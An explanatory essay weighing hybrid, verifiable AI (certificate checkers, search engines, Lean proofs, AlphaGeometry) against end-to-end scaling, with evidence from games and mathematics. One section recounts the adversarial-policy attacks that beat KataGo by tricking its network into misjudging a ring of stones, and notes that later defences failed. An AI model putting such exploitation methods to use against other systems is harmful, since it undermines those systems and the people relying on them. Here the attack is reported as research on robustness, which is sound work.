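# Can hybrid, verifiable AI keep pace with end-to-end scaling? The track record and a forecast

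## Hybrid systems, end-to-end learning and what keeping pace would mean

Artificial intelligence has two long-standing methods. Symbolic AI works with explicit statements that a person can read, such as if–then rules, logical formulas, computer code or the tree of legal moves in chess. Neural networks work with layers of numerical weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Symbolic programs led early on, but neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s and now include the language models behind today's chatbots.

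A hybrid system connects a learned network to an explicit symbolic part, such as rules, a search procedure, a solver or a proof checker. Much of the literature calls these systems neurosymbolic, and *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence* (Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) describes the field about as broadly. The alternative is end-to-end learning, in which developers train one network to go from raw input to output with no hand-written stages in between. They improve it mainly by scaling, which means adding data, computation and parameters (the adjustable weights).

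Some researchers want hybrids because they expect them to perform better. Others want assurance, because a symbolic part can sometimes prove that an answer is right, which a network's own confidence cannot do. An assurance-oriented architecture is a system designed so that its important outputs or actions come with a checkable guarantee. If such systems fall years behind, people will probably use them only where a mistake would be very serious. If they keep up, the case for running important systems without guarantees gets much weaker.

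### A route planner and its checker

Suppose a delivery firm wants the shortest route from its depot S to a customer T. The map has five one-way roads: S to A (2 km), S to B (5 km), A to B (1 km), B to T (2 km) and A to T (6 km). An end-to-end planner is a network that takes the map as input and outputs a route, in this case S–A–B–T, which is 5 km long. Its routes may nearly always be the shortest, but nobody can tell from a route alone whether a shorter one exists.

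So the firm has the network also list every place's distance from the depot: S 0, A 2, B 3, T 5. A second program checks three things. The depot's number must be 0. On every road in the map, the number at the start plus the road's length must be at least the number at the end. On the roads of the proposed route, that sum must equal the number at the end.

These checks prove that the proposed route is the shortest. The listed number can rise along any road by at most that road's length, so any trip from S (0) to T (5) must cover at least 5 km, and the equalities show that the proposed route covers exactly 5. If the network had proposed S–B–T at 7 km, with B at 5 and T at 7, the check would have failed on the road from A to B, because 2 + 1 is less than 5. Raising A's number to 4 would fix that road but make the check fail on the road from S to A.

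The specification states precisely what the output must satisfy. In this example, the output must be a shortest route from S to T on the map. The list of distances is the certificate, which is evidence a program can check with less computation than it would need to find the answer. The second program is the verifier, which decides mechanically whether the output meets the specification.

A verifier can have bugs too, and Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, dealt with that problem for this very task. Write φ(x) for the conditions that the input x must meet (a well-formed map, no negative lengths, a depot that is on the map), ψ(x, y) for the specification of the output y, and W(x, y, w) for the property that the certificate w must have. She proved two things. The first is the implication

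φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y),

so a good certificate really does establish a correct answer. The second is that the checking program always halts on valid input and accepts exactly when W holds. (In her version the distances are the output and a tree of routes is the certificate, but the logic is the same.) She wrote both proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, that is, software in which people write proofs as code and a small trusted kernel checks every step. The checker and its verification together take about 450 lines.

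Checking the routes means looking at each road once. Finding them can take far longer. If some lengths may be negative, as when an electric van regains charge downhill, the standard Bellman-Ford algorithm needs time proportional to the number of places multiplied by the number of roads. *Verifying Shortest Paths in Linear Time* (2024) lists navigation, emergency response and network security as uses for such certificates. But side constraints, such as a limit on tolls or on the driver's hours, make it much harder both to find the best route and to certify it.

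The guarantee also covers only what the specification states. Rizkallah's theorem assumes a valid input, so it guarantees nothing about what her checker does with a malformed map. If a road closed this morning and the map does not show it, the verifier will accept a route that the van cannot drive. The specification may also set the wrong goal, for example if the firm actually wanted the quickest route.

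### Four roles for a symbolic part

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed six types of hybrid system, according to how the neural and symbolic parts connect. Schmid's *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* discusses his list alongside several rival classifications and cautions that nearly every complex AI system now consists of modules, so having modules does not by itself make a system a hybrid. For assurance, how the parts connect matters less than what the symbolic part does, and it can play four roles.

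A hybrid system can hold human knowledge, such as the rule "lorries may not use this bridge", in the form of facts and rules that people wrote down because they believed them. Engineers can keep these in a database that the network draws on. They can also use them in training, by adding a penalty to the loss function (the number that training tries to reduce) whenever an output breaks a rule.

The non-learned part of a hybrid system can be an exact engine for search or simulation. In such a route planner, the neural network estimates which roads are promising, and an ordinary search program extends routes junction by junction and adds up their true lengths.

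It can be a checker of outputs, like the verifier above.

Or it can be a proof about the network itself. Someone proves in advance that the network will never use a road marked closed on any map of a certain kind. Nothing then needs checking while the van is on the road, but the proof has to cover every possible input and account for all the network's weights.

One system can combine several of these. Later sections test each role against end-to-end learning, in the fields where researchers have tried it.

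Researchers disagree about whether all four should have the same name. D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguishes integration from hybrid systems. In integration, logic shapes the network's architecture or loss function. In hybrid systems, the parts stay separate, as when a proof assistant checks a language model's outputs. He also denies that a language model is neurosymbolic just because its inputs and outputs are symbols. Gary Marcus, the best-known advocate of hybrids, uses a broader definition that includes language models that run code. Below, "hybrid" covers both integration and systems with separate parts.

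### The bitter lesson and the replies to it

The most cited argument against building knowledge into AI is Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues from the history of AI that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but in the long run it plateaus and even inhibits progress. In his account, the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation by search and learning.

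Sutton's reason is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, methods that can use more computation will overtake those that can't. He grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice because time spent on one leaves less for the other.

Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models beat programs with hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive, deep search, and Sutton notes that learning did not play a big part. He names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily".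 Searching through legal moves is a symbolic procedure, so the essay is evidence against relying on stored human knowledge and, if anything, supports exact engines. It does not discuss proofs or automated checkers.

This half of the argument is easy to overlook. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a feature that first appeared in Nature in November 2025, retells the chess story as a win for programs fed with lots of game data, which is not what Sutton wrote. In the same feature, Sutton goes further than his essay requires, saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". It is unclear how broadly he means this. People also write proof checkers by hand, but a proof checker contains rules of logic rather than anyone's opinions about chess or traffic.

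Sutton's essay generalises from four fields that he picked as evidence after the fact, and he does not say how long the long run is. He writes that the only structure modern vision networks use is convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but people designed convolution too.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue for hybrid systems by listing six limits of purely neural models: weak structured reasoning, a need for a lot of data, difficulty using expert knowledge, opacity, a lack of guarantees, and failure when the world differs from the training data. Scale may remove the first limit, because their evidence for it comes largely from tests of language models between 2022 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The lack of guarantees is different because a network computes a probability distribution over possible outputs, and an output that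 breaks a rule can remain possible however rare training makes it. Belle and Marcus think hybrids are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and they warn against treating them as a magic solution for trustworthiness.

In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) argue mainly from cost. They cite an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, more than researchers outside the large companies can afford. They also say model sizes double about every six months. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, and for decades performance per watt rose with them. AI scaling has no such offsetting gain in efficiency, and they propose symbolic knowledge as a way to get one. Their best example is a system that predicts the motion of an off-road vehicle and has the conservation laws of physics built in. It matched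 the state of the art with 1% of the training data and 96.9% fewer parameters. In another example, a 7-billion-parameter language model worked with a 2-billion-parameter probabilistic model that handled logical constraints. Human raters judged the text and how well it followed the constraints, and the pair beat the much larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by over 30%. These results are striking, but they come from tasks where someone could write down the relevant rules beforehand, so they are limited evidence about tasks where nobody can.

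Velasquez and colleagues cite AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, as a counterexample to Sutton. AlphaStar first learned from 987,000 replays of games by the top 22% of players, and a version without the human strategies did much worse than both the full system and human amateurs. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because replays are data, so AlphaStar is evidence for the value of human examples more than for symbolic rules. Its critics also concede that longer training might have closed the gap. Deng and Li (2025) seem to make a better point in *How large language models need symbolism*. They argue that scaling laws work only where data are abundant, and that data are often scarce at the frontier of a subject.

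### Hybrid does not mean verified

A system can include logic and still have little or nothing proven about it. Suppose a planner's engineers put the bridge rule into training as a penalty. Belle and Marcus point out that a network may break such a rule after training, and there is evidence that networks sometimes learn properties other than the intended ones. That planner is a hybrid, but nothing guarantees that it will follow the rule. A planner that uses a network to guide its search computes exact lengths for the routes it tries, but may establish nothing about the ones it skips. Rules that researchers extract from a trained network call for the same caution. D'Avila Garcez stresses that such rules describe the network only up to an error in fidelity, the measure of how closely they match its behaviour. Even conclusions that follow logically from the rules therefore hold only approximately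 for the network.

A verified system can contain a fully end-to-end generator. Rizkallah's checker works with any path-finding program that supplies the certificate, and that program could be a neural network that nobody understands. Suppose the network is right on nine maps out of ten. Every route that passes the check is still a shortest route, and on the tenth map the system tries again or returns nothing. Rizkallah calls this instance correctness. The proof covers each accepted answer but doesn't establish whether the program that found it is correct in general. The whole system is a hybrid, and its owner can replace the network with a better one without redoing the proof. But the proof doesn't guarantee how often the system will return an answer.

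This arrangement has little practical value for shortest routes, since Dijkstra's algorithm finds them quickly without any network. It is useful when no known algorithm finds an answer quickly but checking one still takes little computation.

### Three measures of pace

Whether one kind of system keeps pace with another depends on the measure. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well a system does its tasks), cost (how much it costs to build and run) and date (how soon it can exist).

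The simplest measure is the difference in score between the hybrid and end-to-end systems on one task at one date. It is easy to misread near the top of a scale. A rise from 90% to 95% is five points, the same as a rise from 50% to 55%, but it halves the errors. When both systems score close to 100%, the difference stops being informative.

Lag measures the same gap in months. It is the time since the capability frontier, the best performance of any existing system, was at the trailing system's current level. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. The same point gap can correspond to a different number of months. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but they came out more than eight months apart. Lag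 also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag of open models at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. A comparison of hybrids with end-to-end models can use the same method, but if the hybrid has never reached a score that the frontier has passed, only its minimum lag is known.

The last measure is the extra cost of equal performance. It comes from work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, expresses a loss of performance as the additional computation, at the time of use, that would make it good. If a safer model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100%. (For a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives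 40%. Counted in the same way as the first case it should be 30%, since one of the four answers was due anyway.)

Suppose a generator's attempts each pass a checker with probability p, independently of earlier attempts, and one check takes a fraction c of the compute of one attempt. The system needs 1/p attempts on average, so the extra compute over a single unchecked attempt is (1 + c)/p − 1. With c at 1%, this is 102% if half the attempts pass and about 12% if nine in ten do. The checked system also performs better, because the unchecked planner would have been wrong on the maps where its attempt failed the check.

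Computation is only part of the assurance cost, which is the total computing, labour and lost performance that a guarantee entails. People must also spend time writing the specification and verifying the checker before anyone can use the system. Leike counts such effort as a development tax. He guessed that OpenAI's alignment work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market for language models, but that a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, which do not compete for customers.

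## Games, where learned networks guide rule-based search

Board games are the easiest place to compare hybrids with end-to-end learning. Their rules fit into a short program, so a system can try out moves on an exact internal copy of the board before it plays one. Games also end in a result, so every kind of player can be scored the same way. The hybrid's symbolic part is the program that applies the rules, and the open question is how much it still adds once a network has learned to judge positions well.

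### Alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose White can play A or B. Black has two replies to A, which leave White with scores of 5 and 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B that the program checks leaves White with a score of 1. B is therefore worth at most 1, which is less than A, so the program can skip Black's other replies to B.

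This shortcut is alpha-beta search. The program keeps two numbers as it moves through the tree: alpha, the score its own side can already guarantee, and beta, the score the opponent can already hold it to. It stops examining a position as soon as the result can no longer fall between the two. For a given depth and evaluation function, this never changes the value of the best move. With 30 legal moves in each position, a search four moves ahead for each side has about 660 billion final positions. Alpha-beta evaluates only about 1.6 million of them if the program always tries the best move first.

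Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. In each round, called a simulation, the program starts at the current position and follows the tree down, taking the move with the highest selection score at each point. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds that position and estimates who is winning. Early programs made this estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game, while AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses a neural network. The program then includes the estimate in the running average for each move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. After hundreds of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

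AlphaZero's selection score for a move a is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. The move has had n(a) simulations, and all the moves in the position together have had N. The constant c sets how much the program explores. In AlphaZero it starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly, but take it as 1 here, and suppose that 100 simulations have produced these figures:

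| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration term | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 23 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | −0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The next simulation goes to C because the program has hardly explored it, even though it has the worst average. Suppose this simulation finds a sacrifice, and the network scores the resulting position at +0.60. C's average rises to 0.12, so C also gets the next simulation. If later simulations confirm the sacrifice, C gets most of the visits and the program plays it, although the network initially gave it only a 10% chance. If they refute it, C's average falls again and the search returns to A.

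### What people wrote and what networks learned

Over about 25 years, developers replaced nearly all the hand-written knowledge in the best chess and Go programs with learned networks, but they kept the search.

| System | Rules used inside the search | Judgement of positions | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Hand-written | Hand-written, with thousands of chess features | Alpha-beta |
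| AlphaGo (2016) | Hand-written | Learned from human games, then from self-play | Monte Carlo, partly with fast playouts |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Hand-written | Learned from self-play alone | Monte Carlo |
| MuZero (2019) | Learned | Learned from self-play | Monte Carlo |
| Stockfish up to version 11 | Hand-written | Hand-written | Alpha-beta |
| Stockfish 12 to 16 (2020–2023) | Hand-written | Small network beside the hand-written function | Alpha-beta |
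| Stockfish since 16.1 (February 2024) | Hand-written | Network only | Alpha-beta |

This fits Sutton's argument, since he counted search among the methods that scale. Better judgement can also make up for searching less. In the 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8 that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. DeepMind later used AlphaZero-style training for AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs.

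MuZero went furthest in removing hand-written parts. It was given the legal moves in the real position, but inside the search tree it relied on a network's predictions of what would follow. It matched AlphaZero at board games and could also learn Atari games, for which it had no rules to search with. This weakens assurance, because the search no longer runs on an exact copy of the game.

Stockfish's hand-written knowledge helped produce the training data for its later neural network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the scores of an earlier version that used human chess heuristics.

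### How much search adds

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken about 8,864 days without parallel computing. They trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) with up to 270 million parameters on this dataset, called ChessBench. To choose a move, the program uses the network to predict the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

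They then ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players, and rated the results on the Elo scale:

| Player | Network without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero, value network | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s for each position | – | 2935 |

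Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Its two ratings give the cleanest comparison, because the network is the same and only the search differs. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points stronger has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. The expected score is about 93% for Leela's gap of 440 points and 94% for AlphaZero's gap of 478. Search seems to have mattered even more in Go. In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo, DeepMind rated the network alone at 3055 and the full program at 5185.

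The two Stockfish entries show a similar effect. They use about the same amount of time, because a chess position has about 30 legal moves. One version must divide its time equally among all the moves, while the other can drop bad moves early, which gains it 224 points.

Scale helped the transformers too. Their rating rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million, and by another 40 points when the size doubled. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scaling would close the gap to Stockfish. A network trained on data labelled by an engine is also unlikely to do much better than that engine.

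The paper's most quoted number is the network's rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It isn't comparable to the 2935 in the table, because Ruoss and colleagues anchored their tournament scale to the same network's rating against bots on Lichess, which was only 2299. They suggest that the gap arises because the two pools of players have poorly matched ratings, humans resign lost positions that bots play on, and bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had help from Stockfish, which chose among its top five moves when all of them had a predicted winning chance above 99%, because the network otherwise tended to play won positions without making progress.

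In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) got better results from a network similar in size to the 270M transformer by changing how it represents the board, so that a bishop's square can easily connect to others on its diagonal. Their 240-million-parameter model reached 2385 without search, on a scale tied to the 270M transformer's rating. A version that looks only at the current position beat the 270M transformer's rating with a thirtieth of the computation. So knowledge of the problem's structure can still substitute for scale, at least at this size.

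They also found positions where learned judgement beats deep search. In one game, Leela built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break even with a large advantage. Their network put the probability of a draw at 76%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its own advantage as overwhelming. It continued to do so for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw.

Even so, none of these networks without search reached the 2470 rating that AlphaZero's network gets with 400 simulations. AlphaZero dates from December 2017, so in 2024 the networks were more than six years behind. That gap overstates how hard it is to play well without search, because few people had reason to build a chess champion that way when adding search is so easy.

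### Chess in 2026

Search still determines which chess program is strongest. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, where programs play each other on very powerful hardware, Stockfish won the Season 29 final in April 2026 by 59 to 41 against a newcomer, Reckless. Chessdom, a chess news site, counts it as Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. That run began in 2020, just before Stockfish added its learned network. Leela had won two of the four seasons before the run began.

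General models have improved quickly at chess. In mid-November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, is rated 345 on the same list, below the 400 assigned to a program that moves at random. These ratings are rough. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games at the relevant setting, so its 95% interval runs from 2038 to 2449.

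Ratings from different tests are hard to compare. *Game Arena* (2026), which describes a Google-backed competition between language models, rates Gemini 3 Pro at 1325 on its own scale, while chessbenchllm rates the same model at 1963. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, rated 1755 against bots in the ChessBench study and 1643 on chessbenchllm. If that 112-point gap is a fair guide, Gemini 4 Carbon's chessbenchllm rating of 2243 corresponds to about 2355 against bots. That would put Gemini 4 Carbon, the best general model, about level with the 270M chess specialist without search and about 265 points behind Leela with 400 simulations, which rated 2620 against bots.

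General models also still produce illegal moves. Chessbenchllm allows one retry before it counts the game as lost. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt is legal 99.5% of the time, so if errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of at least one illegal first attempt in a game of 40 moves. Stockfish doesn't make illegal moves because it chooses from a list of legal ones that its rules program generates.

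Training on search can take a language model further. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports that the rating of its model, QUEEN, rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of distilling search into the model. QUEEN finished over 450 points above the best general model tested, though still behind Leela. QUEEN and the ChessBench transformer are evidence that a network can absorb much of what search finds, but both needed a search program to learn from.

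### Real-time play and hidden information

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did without tree search. In 2019, AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, ahead of 99.8% of ranked human players, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between teams of five. In both games, players act many times a minute, choose among thousands of actions or more, and can't see most of what the other side is doing, so a tree of exact positions is of little use. The networks learned to act directly. AlphaStar learned from human replays and then from playing against versions of itself, while OpenAI Five learned from self-play alone. These are the strongest cases in games for end-to-end learning, although OpenAI Five left a few decisions, such as the order in which to buy items, to hand-written scripts.

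Hidden information changes what a program has to search, but does not by itself rule search out. A poker position has no single value, because the worth of a bet depends on which other hands the player would have bet with. DeepStack, a 2017 program for two-player poker, therefore tracked the probability of every hand that each player might hold. It searched a few actions ahead and used a network to estimate what each of those hands was worth where the search stopped. Libratus, from the same year, used no neural network. It recalculated its strategy during each hand and beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

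In the board game Diplomacy, seven players also negotiate, making and breaking alliances in conversation. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planning engine that predicted the other players' moves and chose its own. Over 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It needed both parts because the planner couldn't write messages and the language model relied on the planner for strategy.

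### Language models that write the rules

Every search program described so far, except MuZero, needed a person to write down the rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave that job to a language model. The model receives an English description of the game and records of five games played at random. It then writes a Python program, called the code world model, with functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, and determine whether the game is over and who has won. The system tests the program against the recorded games, and the model revises it until every test passes or a budget runs out. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the finished program to play the game, running 1,000 simulations per move.

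In card games, some information is hidden from the planner, so the language model writes a second function that generates possible hidden cards and past actions consistent with what the player has observed.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games, including four they had invented so that the model could not know them from training. It beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played directly, in nine of them. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as the same search running on the true rules. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the program still got fewer than 80% of test transitions right after 500 calls to the language model. It beat Gemini anyway, mainly because Gemini played very poorly and often forfeited.

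The weak opponent matters for the other results as well. Chessbenchllm rates Gemini 2.5 Pro below random play at chess, and a late-2026 model choosing moves directly would be a much harder test. But newer models also write better programs, and small ones may soon be good enough to write them for simple games. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write such programs, using automatic checks as the reward. The model improved, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

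In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the basic experiment with small models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. In Connect Four, search using a program written by GPT-5.4-mini won 29 games and lost 1 against the same model choosing moves directly. The whole match cost about 14 cents in language model calls.

The paper's main finding, however, is that a program encoding a game's rules can pass its tests and still weaken the planner that uses it. Aguilar Martín took a small chess-like game and added a rule that if it reaches 100 moves without a winner, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players, but roughly half of games between competent ones. A program that leaves the rule out can pass every test based on random games, and it is right about more than 98% of the positions its own planner visits. Yet a planner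 using a hand-written version of that program scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% in a fair match.

Language models made the same mistake when their instructions left out the rule. In 20 attempts, nine programs passed the tests, each time because the rule had not decided any of the sampled games. Those nine scored 34.5%. With the full rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%. The models did not work out the missing rule even when given more example games.

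The chance that a test of N random games misses a rule is (1 − r)^N, where r is the chance that one random game triggers it. With r at 2.53%, 40 games miss the rule 36% of the time and 200 games miss it 0.6% of the time. Aguilar Martín calculates the expected harm by multiplying this chance by the loss in score from the missing rule. This only works for known rules, because nobody can calculate r for a rule they have forgotten.

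"Verified" in the paper's title means only that a program passed sampled tests. This is much weaker than a check like Rizkallah's for shortest routes, which comes with a proof. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín could test more thoroughly by comparing the program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions. Larger games have too many positions for this, so the tests need to include the kind of play that will actually occur. In a tiny hidden-information game built for the purpose, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing just one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

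### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program in the AlphaZero style, far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though ordinary amateurs could easily beat the adversarial program. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat top Go programs without computer help.

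KataGo's rules program worked correctly throughout these games, so every move it searched was legal, but the network evaluated the ring incorrectly. The same network also determines which moves get simulated, so the search probably ran few simulations of the moves that would have saved the stones. Searching longer made the attack less successful but did not stop it. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against attackers and a different type of network, and newly trained attackers beat all three.

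Search gives a guarantee only if it follows every relevant line to the end of the game, where the result follows from the rules and no network evaluation is needed. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for checkers in 2007, after a computation that began in 1989, and proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In chess, complete tables of proven results cover positions with at most seven pieces, including the kings.

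## Mathematics, where language models work with a proof checker

Schaeffer's result on checkers is a theorem because the computation behind it covered every relevant line of play. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no program can check the cases one by one, but a proof is finite and a program can check every step of it. The symbolic part is stronger in mathematics than in chess because a proof checker can establish that an answer is right, while the rules program in a chess engine guarantees only that moves are legal. In 2024 it was unclear whether systems that use a checker could keep up with models that write proofs in English. The evidence since then is fairly good because both kinds of system have attempted the same competition problems every July.

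### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Producing one used to take a lot of work. After Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, he and his collaborators worked from 2003 to 2014 to turn that proof into a formal one.

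Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a proof assistant of the same general kind as Isabelle/HOL. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Lean's library, Mathlib, as his main reason for choosing it. Mathlib collects definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked, so a new proof can start from them. Here is a complete proof in Lean:

```
theorem small_step (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
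  have h₃ : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le h₃
```

The first line states the theorem. It takes three natural numbers and two assumptions, h₁ and h₂, and the claim, that a ≤ c + 1, follows the last colon. The second line uses a library theorem that turns proofs of x ≤ y and y ≤ z into a proof of x ≤ z. This gives h₃, that a ≤ c. The last line proves the claim by applying to h₃ another library theorem, which turns a proof of x ≤ y into a proof of x ≤ y + 1.

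Lean treats each statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". The kernel checks a proof by checking that the types fit. If the assumptions in the second line were swapped to h₂ h₁, Lean would reject the line. The theorem would take b ≤ c from h₂ and then require a fact of the form c ≤ something, but h₁ is the assumption that a ≤ b.

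In longer proofs, people rely on tactics, which are small programs that search for proof steps automatically. A tactic may have bugs, and a language model may have chosen it, but neither affects correctness because the tactic must still produce a full proof object that the kernel accepts. People can also leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and Lean will compile the file with a warning, so compiling alone doesn't show that the code proves anything.

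### AlphaGeometry and its symbolic rivals

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, the first hybrid to approach the level of the best school-age competitors. AlphaGeometry works only on geometry and does not use Lean. It combines a deduction engine, which derives everything it can from a diagram by fixed rules, with a small language model that proposes additions to the diagram.

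In a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, the task might be to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine can't prove this from the triangle as given, the language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine runs again and deduces that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, because they have three pairs of equal sides, and so the two angles are equal. If the first addition doesn't help, the model proposes another. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, because every deduction comes from the engine.

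Few geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They drew random diagrams, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Points that a proof used but the theorem's statement did not mention became training examples of useful added constructions. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed an added construction.

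AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school pupils. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26. Its deduction engine alone solved 14, or 18 when people wrote rules for adding points.

Later work made the benefit of adding a learned part less clear. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s that turns the diagram into polynomial equations and works out whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with 10 of the 30 problems, but Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it. Combined with a deduction engine like AlphaGeometry's, it solved 21 on a laptop, with five minutes for each problem. In late 2025 Duan, Liang and colleagues went further with HAGeo, which uses hand-written heuristics instead of a neural network to choose what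 to add to the diagram.

| System | Solved, of 30 | Has a learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 | No |
| Engine with hand-written rules for additions | 18 | No |
| Engine and Wu's method | 21 | No |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Yes |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 | Yes |
| HAGeo | 28 | No |

This is the reverse of Sutton's pattern, since hand-written knowledge came later and did better. I would not draw strong conclusions from 30 old problems that every later team could study, and Sutton could reply that geometry is small enough for people to write down most of what matters. DeepMind's successor, AlphaGeometry 2, also improved a lot and solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. But the table weakens the common view that AlphaGeometry's language model did something symbolic methods could not.

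### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, handles algebra and number theory and uses Lean. Its training resembles AlphaZero's, with Lean in place of the rules of chess. A position is the list of goals left to prove, a move is a tactic, and the game is won when no goals remain. The network generates tactics, Lean runs them and returns the new goals, and a tree search selects which branches to try next. Each finished proof becomes training data for the network.

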